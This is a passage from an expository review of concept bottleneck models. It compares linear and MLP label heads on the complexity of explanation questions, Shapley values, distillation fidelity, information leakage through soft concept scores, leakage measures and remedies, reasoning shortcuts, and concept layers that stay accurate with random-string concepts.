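| Is this set of concept values a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
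| With some concepts fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. If a question is NP-complete, a correct "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence, such as a list of concepts to change, but nobody knows a method that always finds that evidence quickly. If a question is coNP-complete, a correct "no" can be checked quickly in the same way, for example with one setting of the other concepts that breaks a supposed sufficient reason. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions would remain hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in one step, and that counting problems in the class #P are harder still.

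The perceptron's advantage comes from its fixed weights. Take a head that answers "yes" when

3c₁ + 2c₂ − c₃ − 2

is at least 0, and an input with the first two concepts present and the third absent. The score is 3. Barceló and colleagues rank each concept by how much it supports the answer, which is its weight if it is present and minus its weight if it is absent. The ranking here is 3, 2 and 1. To find the fewest changes that flip the answer, one changes concepts in that order. Changing the first gives a score of 0, which is still "yes", and changing the second as well gives −2, so the minimum is two.

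The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. Keeping the top concept and setting the others to their worst values gives a sum of 3 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 0. The answer is still "yes", so the top concept alone is sufficient.

Concepts in an MLP can't be ranked this way, because the support each concept gives depends on the others. Barceló and colleagues also show that MLPs can compute any logical formula. For concepts that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − c) computes "not c", and ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1) computes "c₁ and c₂". A general method for answering questions about MLPs would therefore have to answer the same questions about every logical formula, including the hardest ones.

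Debot and colleagues want to verify the property "never predict 'apple' when 'blue' is active". This is a case of the third question, because the property holds exactly when "blue" alone is a sufficient reason for "not apple". Checking it is therefore coNP-complete for MLP heads in general, but quick for a perceptron or a decision diagram.

Linear heads and decision diagrams are each easier for one of the questions, so neither ranks above the other. Exact counting has the same complexity for linear heads and MLPs, but Barceló and colleagues found a difference for approximate counting. There is an efficient method for counting to within any chosen percentage for perceptrons, and under standard assumptions there is none for MLPs. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because it only estimates the share of settings that give "yes" to within a few percentage points. If one setting in a trillion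 gives "yes", the sample will almost certainly miss it.

### What the results mean for a small head

These statements concern the worst case as models grow, so they do not show that a particular trained head is hard to analyse. For ten hard concepts, a developer can answer all four questions from the 1,024-row table. Checking every possible sufficient reason for one input takes at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 look-ups, because each finding can be "kept", "free and present" or "free and absent".

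The results mean that no one should expect a method to be fast for every MLP head with 112 concepts, but a particular head may still be easy to analyze. On the 85-concept animal task, the MLP and linear heads were equally accurate, so the MLP might have learned something close to a weighted sum. A solver might then answer most questions about it quickly, though a developer can't count on this before trying.

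A shallow head is not automatically safe either, since Barceló and colleagues proved that the hardness already holds for a small, fixed number of layers. Using a finer measure, and under an additional assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, they also showed that finding the fewest changes is easier for networks with six layers than for networks with 36. That result doesn't apply to the choice between two layers and three, the usual range for label heads.

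Barceló and colleagues caution that their measure depends on which questions one picks, and that most definitions of interpretability concern human understanding, which a theory of computing time does not describe. A computer can easily answer questions about a linear head with 112 weights, but a person would still find the head tedious to read. The theorems support the view that MLP heads are less interpretable, but they prove only that some questions about them are computationally harder to answer.

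### Shapley values over concepts

Shapley values divide a prediction's score among the concepts. The method starts from a reference input, such as one with every concept absent, and switches the concepts to their actual values one at a time. Each concept's Shapley value is the average change in score from switching it, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the actual score and the reference score.

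In a linear head, a concept's Shapley value is its weight times its change from the reference, which a reader could already see without the method. In the head that computes 2a + 2b − 4ab, when both concepts are present and the reference has both absent, whichever concept is added first raises the score by 2 and the other then lowers it by 2. Each concept's average is therefore 0, which suggests that neither matters. But removing either one raises the score from 0 to 2, which could change the label.

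The additive guarantee therefore concerns the total, not the effect of changing a concept, which is what a radiologist wants to know when considering a correction. The values also depend on the reference. Computing them exactly for k concepts requires scores for up to 2ᵏ combinations of actual and reference values. This is easy for ten concepts, but for 112, developers have to use samples or approximations.

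Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, raise a more general objection to SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and to LIME, which fits a simple model near one input. Both approximate the black box with a linear function around the input being explained. Users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far from the input it holds, so they can't safely base decisions on it. Schwartz and colleagues instead want explanations that determine the prediction, so that any two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. A minimal sufficient reason meets that condition, but a list of Shapley values in general doesn't.

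### Copying the head into a tree

Distillation trains a readable model to imitate an unreadable one. For a label head, a developer can collect concept patterns, record the head's prediction for each, and fit a small decision tree to those predictions instead of the true labels. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which its prediction matches the head's.

Fidelity is an average, so a copy with a high score can still be wrong on important cases. Rudin objects that a copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If the MLP head treats patients with asthma differently and they make up 2% of the cases, a tree that copies the head but leaves out asthma can have 98% fidelity and miss the rule a doctor most needs to see.

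The fidelity figure also has a margin of error. The Hoeffding inequality, which Debot and Marra use for their side-channel score, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94% for 90% fidelity on 1,000 independent test images. This interval applies only to images like those in the test set, and only if the developer did not use the test images to build the tree.

High fidelity does not show that the copy uses the same concepts as the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a copy can use race where the original uses the other two.

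Concepts are often correlated in the same way. Suppose hardened bone and a narrow joint space usually appear together, and the head uses only the narrowing. A tree trained to copy the head could split on hardened bone instead and still agree with the head on nearly every X-ray. If a radiologist then corrects the hardened bone score, the tree's answer changes but the head's stays the same. A developer can look for such errors by also measuring fidelity on patterns with one or two concepts changed, as they would be after a correction.

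Barbiero and colleagues add that a copy doubles the verification work, because someone must check that the tree matches the head and then that the user understands the tree. With ten hard concepts, the first check can be complete, since a tree can match the head on all 1,024 rows (100% fidelity). But Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful explanation makes the original unnecessary. If the tree is small enough to read, the developer could deploy it instead of the MLP head. If it needs hundreds of branches, it is exact but hardly easier to understand than the table.

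Lipton warns that explanations added after training can mislead, especially when someone tunes them to satisfy an audience. If a developer chooses a tree because doctors find it plausible, it might agree with the head less often than a tree the doctors find strange. Reporting the tree's fidelity at least lets users see how often it agrees with the head.

### Ten named inputs or thousands of pixels

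Defenders of MLP heads can accept these difficulties and still argue that a small network over named concepts is far easier to examine than a network over pixels. The knee model's encoder has about 11 million weights, thousands of times as many as its MLP head. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and no one can list every combination of those values or make sense of most of them.

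The explanations are also easier to understand when they use concepts. Methods that find sufficient reasons usually work with low-level features such as pixels, which Canizales and colleagues say often lack conceptual meaning, and these methods struggle with large networks. Applied to concepts, such a method returns a statement like "narrowing and one bone spur are enough for 'severe'". The test is also simpler in a bottleneck model than in their classifiers, because a developer can set a concept's value directly.

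Lipton's argument gives the defenders of nonlinear heads some support. He denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The linear head for the birds has seven times as many weights as the knee model's MLP head. But interpretability also depends on what the weights mean. Each weight in the bird head is the amount one named attribute counts towards one species, whereas no weight in the MLP has such a meaning on its own. A person interested in one species needs to read only 112 of the bird head's weights.

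Linear weights can mislead as well. Lipton notes that the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or a weak immune system. A linear head might give a bone spur a negative weight just because the other nine findings already account for the disease. The weight would correctly describe how the head works, but a radiologist could easily take it to mean that bone spurs make the disease less likely.

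The reply is strongest for up to about 50 hard concepts, where a computer can test any stated property on every row, but someone still has to think of the property. A developer who never suspects that asthma lowers the predicted risk in one group won't write a test for it, though she might notice an unexpected negative weight in a linear head. Listing the range of each concept's effect can reveal a reversal that nobody thought to test for, but it also produces reversals for combinations of concepts that no patient has.

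Under Rudin's proposal, it is also not enough for a nonlinear head to be easier to examine than a pixel network if a readable head would do the job equally well. The case for nonlinear heads then depends on the tasks where they perform better, such as those that follow a rule with strong interactions among a few concepts. Those interactions also make Shapley values misleading and sufficient reasons long.

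The reply is much weaker for soft scores, which the knee model uses. The head can give different outputs for scores of 0.93 and 0.95, although a radiologist would read both as "present". Neither a table of hard concepts nor a tree with a single split at 0.5 would capture this difference. To find it, a developer would have to search among scores that mean the same thing to a person.

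## Can a flexible head read class information hidden in the concept scores?

Suppose an encoder scores the concept "bone spur present" at 0.62 for knees with a normal joint space and at 0.71 for knees with a narrow one. Both scores round to "present", so a radiologist sees the same finding. A head that receives the exact scores can still tell the two kinds of knee apart, which is called leakage because joint space is not part of the concept.

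An MLP head needs only four ReLU units to read the difference:

100 × [ReLU(c − 0.69) − ReLU(c − 0.70) − ReLU(c − 0.72) + ReLU(c − 0.73)].

This equals 1 for scores from 0.70 to 0.72, and 0 for scores below 0.69 or above 0.73, so the head can change the grade for exactly those knees. A linear head has only one weight for the concept, so it can put a threshold between 0.62 and 0.71, but it must then treat a score of 0.95 as even stronger evidence of a narrow joint.

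### How the information gets into the scores

In joint training, the scores can shift in any direction that helps the head, as long as they still predict the concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays with models that had only one of the ten findings as a concept. A head given the radiologists' true value for that finding had an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models had RMSEs between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. For one finding, the RMSE was 0.44 with the model's own score and 0.80 with the true value, so the score must have carried much information about the grade beyond the finding itself.

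Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found the same effect when a concept was missing. In their data, the label is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are present, but the model learned only two of the concepts. Those two agree half of the time, and then they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third concept, which is equally likely to be present or absent. Even with the true values of the two learned concepts, the best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. The jointly trained model, which had a small MLP head, exceeded 90%.

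Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the encoder and the head independently. Sequential training also hides the label from the encoder, and their sequential models came much closer to the true-value head, with errors between 0.56 and 0.76. But Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur even when the label does not influence the encoder. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are absent from every remaining image, so their true values cannot help predict whether a digit is odd or even. An MLP head trained on the encoder's two probabilities still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

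They explain this by how classifiers work. A concept's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also indicates the input's position along the direction that crosses the boundary. In the digit images, the scores correlated with position along the direction in which the images differ most (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Each additional concept can add the input's position along another direction.

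### An MLP head that recovered 86% of the loss

Mahinpei and colleagues illustrate the effect on accuracy with artificial data. Each input is a point in a plane divided into three regions, one per concept, so exactly one concept is present at a time. The label is "yes" for about 60% of the points, and its boundary cuts across the regions. Every network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The researchers trained the encoder first and then trained the head on its scores.

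| What the network received | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Concept scores limited to between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Concept scores without limits | 95.9% |
| The two input numbers | 99.3% |

The head on unlimited scores was 21.4 percentage points more accurate than the head on true concepts, or 86% of the gap between the concepts and the direct network. Nonlinear combination of concepts contributed nothing to this gain. Both heads were MLPs, and with exactly one of three concepts present, there are only three patterns, so even a linear head can assign any label to each. The encoder had barely moved the input points in the plane, so the head could draw the label's boundary almost as well as if it had received the input. A developer who saw only the total accuracies might wrongly conclude that the MLP head recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck by combining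 concepts nonlinearly.

The encoder picked the right concept for only 87.0% of the points, but the head predicted the right label for 95.9%. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 distorted the plane more and lowered label accuracy by 6.4 points. Because this limit has nothing to do with what the concepts mean, Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating a soft model's accuracy as evidence that its concepts suit the task.

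The experiment exaggerates how much can leak, because its input had only two numbers and its bottleneck had three outputs. Ten scores cannot preserve an X-ray nearly as completely. But the test it suggests applies to any model. A developer who reports a gain from an MLP head on soft scores should also report the gain on hard scores. De Santis and colleagues did this and found small differences between linear and MLP heads.

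### Linear heads use leaked information too

In joint training, the encoder can arrange the information so that a linear head can use it. Take XOR again, and suppose the encoder learns these scores:

| Concepts truly present | Scores | Sum of scores | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 and 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.4 and 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

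All the scores round to the right concept values, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear head that predicts "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.3 gets every label right, although no linear head can compute XOR from the true concept values. The weights, 1 and 1, are easy to read and make it look as if each concept counts towards the label. If a user enters the correct values as ones and zeros, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head is right only when neither concept is present.

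Parisini and colleagues observed a similar failure in a trained model with a linear head. The task was "at least two of three concepts", which a linear head can compute exactly. The model predicted concepts with 99.5% accuracy and labels with 99.1%, but its label accuracy fell to about 70% when they replaced all the concept scores with the true values. A second model had practically the same concept and label accuracy, and its label accuracy did not fall after the replacement. The first model passed unbounded logits to its head, while the second passed probabilities. Some of the first model's loss may have occurred because the corrected logits differed in size from those in training, but the original accuracy figures did not indicate that it would happen.

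Parisini and colleagues also tested whether a linear head leads to more leakage when the true rule is not linear. They trained models with linear heads on three artificial tasks, then added nonlinear terms to each rule and trained again, using three strengths of concept training for each task. The models leaked more on the nonlinear rule in seven of the nine comparisons, and stronger concept training generally did not offset the increase. The researchers conclude that using a readable head may reduce some of the interpretability it was meant to provide.

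One of the three tasks is doubtful evidence. As printed, its new rule holds when the third concept and at least one of the others are present. A linear head can compute this by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, yet Parisini and colleagues report that a linear head reached only 68.7% on the true concepts. Either the printed rule differs from the one they used, or the head did not train properly. Without that task, at least four of the six remaining comparisons still show more leakage.

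None of these experiments trains a linear and an MLP head on the same task and compares the leakage, which could be greater with either head. With sequential training, the encoder does not adapt to the head, so an MLP can probably extract more from the same scores. Joint training can reward the encoder for leaking the combinations that a linear head can't compute, much as in Debot and Marra's side-channel models.

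### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the model's concept scores with the true concept values. Besides the entropy H(y), the uncertainty about y, they use the mutual information I(c, y), which is how much that uncertainty falls once c is known. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ the true value and y the label. It is the extra information about the label that the score holds beyond the true concept, as a share of all the uncertainty about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for two concepts i and j:

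ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The pairwise measure is positive when two concept scores are more informative about each other than the two true concepts are. A model's ICL is the average of this measure over pairs of concepts, and its CTL is the average of the per-concept measure over its concepts.

In the XOR example, with the four cases equally common, both measures take their highest possible value. Knowing whether one of the concepts is present doesn't help predict the label, which is 1 half of the time either way. But the first concept's score is different in each case (0, 1, 0.4 or 0.6), so it determines the label and CTL is 1. It also determines the second concept's score, even though the true concepts are independent, so ICL is 1 as well.

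Parisini and colleagues compared the measures with the accuracy that a model loses because its head learned from leaky scores. They calculated this loss as the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head after they had corrected every concept. Across many models, CTL correlated with the loss at 0.72 on the birds, 0.49 on images of skin lesions and 0.54 to 0.84 on six artificial datasets, and all eight correlations were statistically significant. ICL correlated at 0.67 on the birds, 0.41 on the skin lesions and 0.48 to 0.86 on the artificial data, and five of the eight correlations were significant. An older measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's score, had a correlation of −0.06 on the skin lesions.

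CTL therefore predicts the response to corrections better than concept accuracy can, but far from perfectly. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and one of 0.49 about a quarter. The bird and skin models had MLP heads with two hidden layers of 64 units, while the models for the "at least two of three" task had linear heads, so the measures are useful with both kinds of head.

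CTL can miss information that only a flexible head can use, because it is computed from one score at a time. Suppose two scores are each either 0.62 or 0.71, the first depending on an unnamed property a and the second on an unnamed property b, and the label is 1 when exactly one of a and b holds. If a and b are independent coin flips, each score is independent of the label and of the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero. An MLP head can still compute the label exactly from the two scores.

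The measures also miss information that doesn't pass through the concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports them for four kinds of model, with one training run each. CTL was 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a CEM. It was lowest, at 0.002, for an energy-based model, because that model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low CTL is therefore reassuring only if the head receives nothing but the concept scores.

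### Rounding the scores or limiting what they carry

Parisini and colleagues found that raising the weight on the concept error during joint training lowers leakage only to a minimum, which is higher when the concept scores are logits than when they are probabilities. At weights above about ten, the models sometimes became less accurate or leaked more again.

Rounding the scores is more drastic. In the hard concept bottleneck models that Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores of 0.62 and 0.71 both reach the head as 1. They also proposed an autoregressive version that predicts the concepts one at a time, so each can depend on the earlier ones. CTL and ICL are close to zero for hard models, as they should be, but hard concepts again limit what any head can achieve.

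Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the scores soft and restrict their content instead. They argue that ordinary training requires a score to predict its concept but never requires it to leave anything else out. Their minimal concept bottleneck model minimises

label error + β × concept error + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the score for concept j, and tⱼ is a target that depends only on the concept's true value (3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent). The developer chooses β and γ. A score of 2.9 for one kind of knee and 3.1 for another now costs something. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and this makes such a small difference nearly useless to the head.

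They tested the models on tasks whose concepts leave out part of what the label depends on, and measured how much the layer of scores revealed about properties outside the concepts. The percentages for unnamed information are the share of the uncertainty about these properties that the scores remove, beyond what the concepts already reveal.

| Model | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: unnamed information | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: unnamed information | Birds: accuracy | Birds: unnamed information |
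|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 45.5% | 72.1% | 19.8% | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 100.0% | 18.1% | 73.8% | 18.5% | 77.6% | 3.8% |
| Autoregressive, hard | 29.7% | 18.4% | 68.9% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 3.9% |
| Minimal, small γ | 100.0% | 2.5% | 72.4% | 18.0% | 78.3% | 3.4% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 32.2% | 0.2% | 70.8% | 18.1% | 77.4% | 2.8% |
| Minimal, large γ | 30.1% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 17.6% | 73.5% | 2.4% |

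In the shapes task, the model has to say which of four shapes an object has, but the concepts record only the object's colour and size. Guessing gives about 25%. The ordinary concept bottleneck model was always right, so nearly all of its accuracy came from leakage. Rounding the scores reduced it to 29.7%. (The autoregressive model's unnamed information stays high because it describes the scores before rounding, and that information never reaches the head.)

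The minimal model with a small γ also classified every example correctly, although its scores held little unnamed information. The measure of unnamed information covers the colours of the floor and wall but not the shape, so the scores must still have contained information about the shape. Only a stronger penalty removed it, and accuracy then fell to about 30%. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider such a drop a defect, because it means the model relies less on information outside the concepts.

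The penalty was less effective on photographs. For CIFAR-10, even a large γ reduced the unnamed information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and it lowered accuracy by three points. On the birds, a medium γ reduced it from 3.8% to 2.8% with almost no loss of accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it from varied data remains difficult. With a small or medium γ, the minimal models did improve more than the other models when users corrected concepts, especially when they corrected only some of them. An ordinary bottleneck model's error could rise as users corrected more concepts.

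Rounding doesn't guarantee that the head learns only what people meant by the concepts, either. Mahinpei and colleagues divided digit images by random planes through pixel space and used the side on which an image fell as a yes-or-no concept, which means nothing to a person. With 100 of these concepts, an MLP head predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy from hard values and 92.4% from soft ones. With a single concept, the accuracies were 55.8% and 59.2%. Many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image in detail, whatever the concepts are called.

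### When a concept has the wrong meaning and the head compensates

With leakage, a score still tracks its concept but also carries extra information. A score can also track a different concept, and a learned head may then adapt to the wrong meaning and still predict the right label. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They mostly studied models that learn from labels alone, without concept annotations.

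Their main example uses pairs of handwritten digit images, labeled 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The concepts are meant to be the digits themselves. Suppose the training pairs are all (even, even), (odd, odd) or (odd, even). A model can then learn to mark each image as 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even, and the head can subtract the second mark from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1.

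Neither rounding nor a linear head prevents this, because the marks are already 0 or 1 and subtraction is a linear rule with weights 1 and −1. A person reading those weights might wonder why a rule about a sum subtracts one of the digits. An MLP head could spread the same rule over dozens of units, and a reader would have no obvious reason to be suspicious.

A learned head allows many more shortcuts than a fixed one. With digits from 0 to 4 and the correct rule fixed in advance, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 wrong ways to assign meanings to the concepts that fit every label. When the model also learns the rule, about 100,000 wrong combinations of meanings and rules fit every label. They also prove that if a task has no such combination, and some assumptions about the data and the head hold, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts and rule, apart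 from harmless changes such as reordering the concepts.

A concept bottleneck model trained on the three kinds of pair had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.99 on new images of the same kinds and 0.01 on (even, odd) pairs. Labelling every digit in the training data raised the score on (even, odd) pairs to only 0.40. The encoder then had the right concepts, but the training data did not determine how the head should treat a combination it had never received. Training the head directly on the true digits as well raised the score to 0.97, but the head's own rule was still unreliable, with an average F1 of 0.69 when given the true digits of such pairs.

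Concept annotations therefore protect well against wrong meanings but only weakly against a wrong rule. The knee model has annotations for all ten findings, which rules out most shortcuts of this kind. Models that get their concepts from an automatic method have less protection. Bortolotti and colleagues also tried several methods that need no annotations, such as training the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts. Of these, only contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered versions of an image alike, made a noticeable difference. It kept the model from merging several digits into one concept but did not give the concepts their intended meanings.

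### Does the model still use only the named concepts?

A defender of soft scores can argue that some leakage is desirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, makes this case on his own account, having led the work on CEMs. Concept sets are usually incomplete, he writes, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation must keep whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, which he writes as

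I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where Y is the label, X the image, C the concepts and R the part of the representation that a correction leaves alone. What the model knows about each concept must also sit in the part that a correction changes. He encourages this by adding a term to the training objective, the label error after every concept has been set to its true value.

His main example is a bird model with 22 concepts, 500 extra unnamed units and a linear head. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units, and predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the model without extra units shared. He asks why, if one model is interpretable, the other is not.

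On at least 25.7% of the photographs, the leaky model is right and the other is wrong. Similar top weights can't explain that difference, which has to come from the unnamed units. Comparing the weights shows that the leaky model uses the concepts sensibly, but not that its predictions follow from them.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if the concepts are incomplete, whether or not it leaks. But incomplete concepts only prevent a full explanation of the true label, not of the model's prediction. A model that uses hard concepts and a readable head may misclassify more than half of the birds, and a person can still trace each wrong answer to the concepts. His stronger point is the practical one that few people would choose such a model. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that developers shouldn't use a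 concept-based model for a task if the true concepts can't predict the label well enough and no further annotations are available.

A plain bottleneck model's layout alone therefore doesn't show that its predictions depend only on the named concepts, and any defence of an MLP head that relies on this claim needs further evidence. A developer can round each score to the nearest value an annotator could have entered, retrain the head on the rounded scores and report how much accuracy is left. The single-finding knee models would probably fail this test badly. The model with all ten findings has a better chance, since a head given their true values has an RMSE of only 0.16, which leaves little for other information to improve.

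## Do readable heads do better?

Critics of MLP heads usually recommend a linear head instead, and some researchers have built heads from decision trees or formulas, which can also express interactions between concepts. But a readable head's inputs may not represent the concepts they are named after, or the head may be too large to follow.

### Linear models that ignore their concepts

Many recent concept bottleneck models need no human annotations. Their developers use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors. Each concept's score is the similarity between the image and the phrase naming that concept. The developers then train a linear encoder to predict these scores from the features of a frozen image network. Any string can serve as a concept, because the vision-language model turns every string into a vector.

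*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested concept bottleneck models with random strings as concepts, for example "hboxpfschan". With a linear head, accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was still above 85%. Words from an article on Roman law also gave high accuracy. Anyone could list these heads' weights, but the lists explained nothing about the photographs.

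This happens because two linear steps in a row amount to one. Write f(x) for the image features, W_c for the encoder's weights, with one row per concept, and W_f for the head's weights, with one row per label. Leaving out constants, the label scores are

ŷ = W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x).

The product W_f W_c is a single table of weights from image features to labels. A linear classifier trained on the features without any concepts has the same form.

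Whether the concepts restrict the model at all depends on W_c. Each row of the product is a weighted sum of the rows of W_c, and the head chooses the weights. The head can therefore reproduce an unconstrained classifier exactly when the rows of W_c span the rows of that classifier. Suppose there are two features, the unconstrained classifier scores "cat" as 3x₁ − x₂, and two meaningless concepts have the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A head with weights 1 and 2 gives

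(x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂,

which is the unconstrained classifier. With only the first concept, the head can produce nothing but multiples of x₁ + x₂, and none of them matches.

If W_c has as many independent rows as there are features, the head can reproduce every linear classifier, so the choice of concepts doesn't affect what the model can compute. ResNet-50, the image network in this experiment, has 2,048 features. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings and, for comparison, 4,751 relevant concepts generated by GPT-3, so both sets were large enough in principle. A smaller set can also suffice if it spans the right directions, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between label scores, and 100 classes have at most 99 independent differences.

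In trained models, the collapse is probably slightly incomplete. The encoder approximates similarity scores, which are weighted sums of the entries in the vision-language model's image vector. If that vector has 1,000 entries, a least-squares fit gives W_c at most 1,000 independent rows, however many strings there are. The penalty that keeps the head's weights sparse also limits what the head can reproduce. With relevant concepts, the linear model reached 87.96%, compared with 91.30% for the unconstrained classifier.

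Antonio De Santis and colleagues describe earlier experiments that fit this account. A linear head without sparsity recovered black-box accuracy from an untrained, random concept layer once there were nearly as many concepts as features, or more. Some researchers found that about half as many concepts as features were enough. In general, the 112 bird concepts are too few for a complete collapse, because 200 species have up to 199 independent differences.

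Replacing the linear head with an MLP does not solve the problem. If W_c has as many linearly independent rows as there are image features, the MLP's first layer can invert the encoder and recover every feature. The model is then an ordinary neural network on those features, and its concept names are as irrelevant as before.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is a nonlinear encoder. Their abstract describes the new layer as sitting between the concept scores and the classifier, which would make it part of the head, but their method section puts the ReLU between two linear layers inside the concept encoder and keeps the head linear. Their results are therefore evidence about encoders, not nonlinear heads. With the ReLU, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered ImageNet100 accuracy by roughly 25 points, while the linear model's accuracy barely changed.

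The nonlinear encoder also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, training the head to imitate the unconstrained classifier as well as to predict the labels.

| Encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Nonlinear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The nonlinear encoder scores 9.0 points below the unconstrained classifier, and distillation closes 3.3 points of that gap. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the gap is 13.7 points and distillation closes only 1.8.

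Even the repaired model depends less on its concepts than one might hope. After a drop of 25 points, it still reaches about 60% accuracy with random strings, on a task where guessing gives 1%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models need further checks for leakage. They also argue that every evaluation should compare relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, a test that works equally well for MLP heads.

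### How many concepts can a person use?

Meaningful concept names don't help if there are too many of them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) puts the upper limit at 32 concepts, based on studies with people. The studies examined how well people recognise concepts in images, how their accuracy and speed change with the number of concepts, how well they predict a model's output from an explanation, and how they trade simplicity against correctness. Two earlier explanation methods used 1,197 concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112.

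The limit may be too strict for a concept bottleneck model. The participants' task included recognising the concepts, whereas a bottleneck model's encoder supplies the concept scores and a user only has to check the ones she doubts. But anyone who wants to predict the model's output still has to combine all the concepts that matter.

By that standard, the full linear head for the birds is not readable either, since even one species has 112 weights, more than three times the limit. The whole head has about a third as many weights as Schwartz and colleagues' two-layer baseline, which has 200 hidden units and 112 × 200 + 200 × 200 = 62,400 weights.

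A limit of 32 concepts also strengthens the case for MLP heads, because a computer can run a small head on every pattern of 32 hard concepts within seconds. A developer could therefore test any stated property of such a head exactly.

Developers usually shorten a linear head by making it sparse, and one measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero weights per label. Antonio De Santis and colleagues object that limiting this number restricts the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes and five weights for each, a model can use at most 15 concepts, but a varied class may need many concepts to cover its different appearances.

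They count the concepts that matter to each decision instead. A concept's contribution to a label is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts is the smallest number whose contributions add up to at least 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 6, 2, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10 and the three largest add up to 9.5, so the number is three.

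The table shows the accuracy of their models, which take their concepts from a trained black box. The last column is the average over six sparsity levels, from 5 to 30 contributing concepts.

| Task | Black box | Five contributing concepts | Average, five to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.15% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

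With about five concepts per decision, the linear head on the birds scores only three points below the black box. An older method that gets its concepts from a language model reached 58.08% at the same sparsity. On this evidence, better concepts helped a readable head far more than nonlinearity did in comparisons on the same bird concepts, where the MLP head gained less than two points over the linear one.

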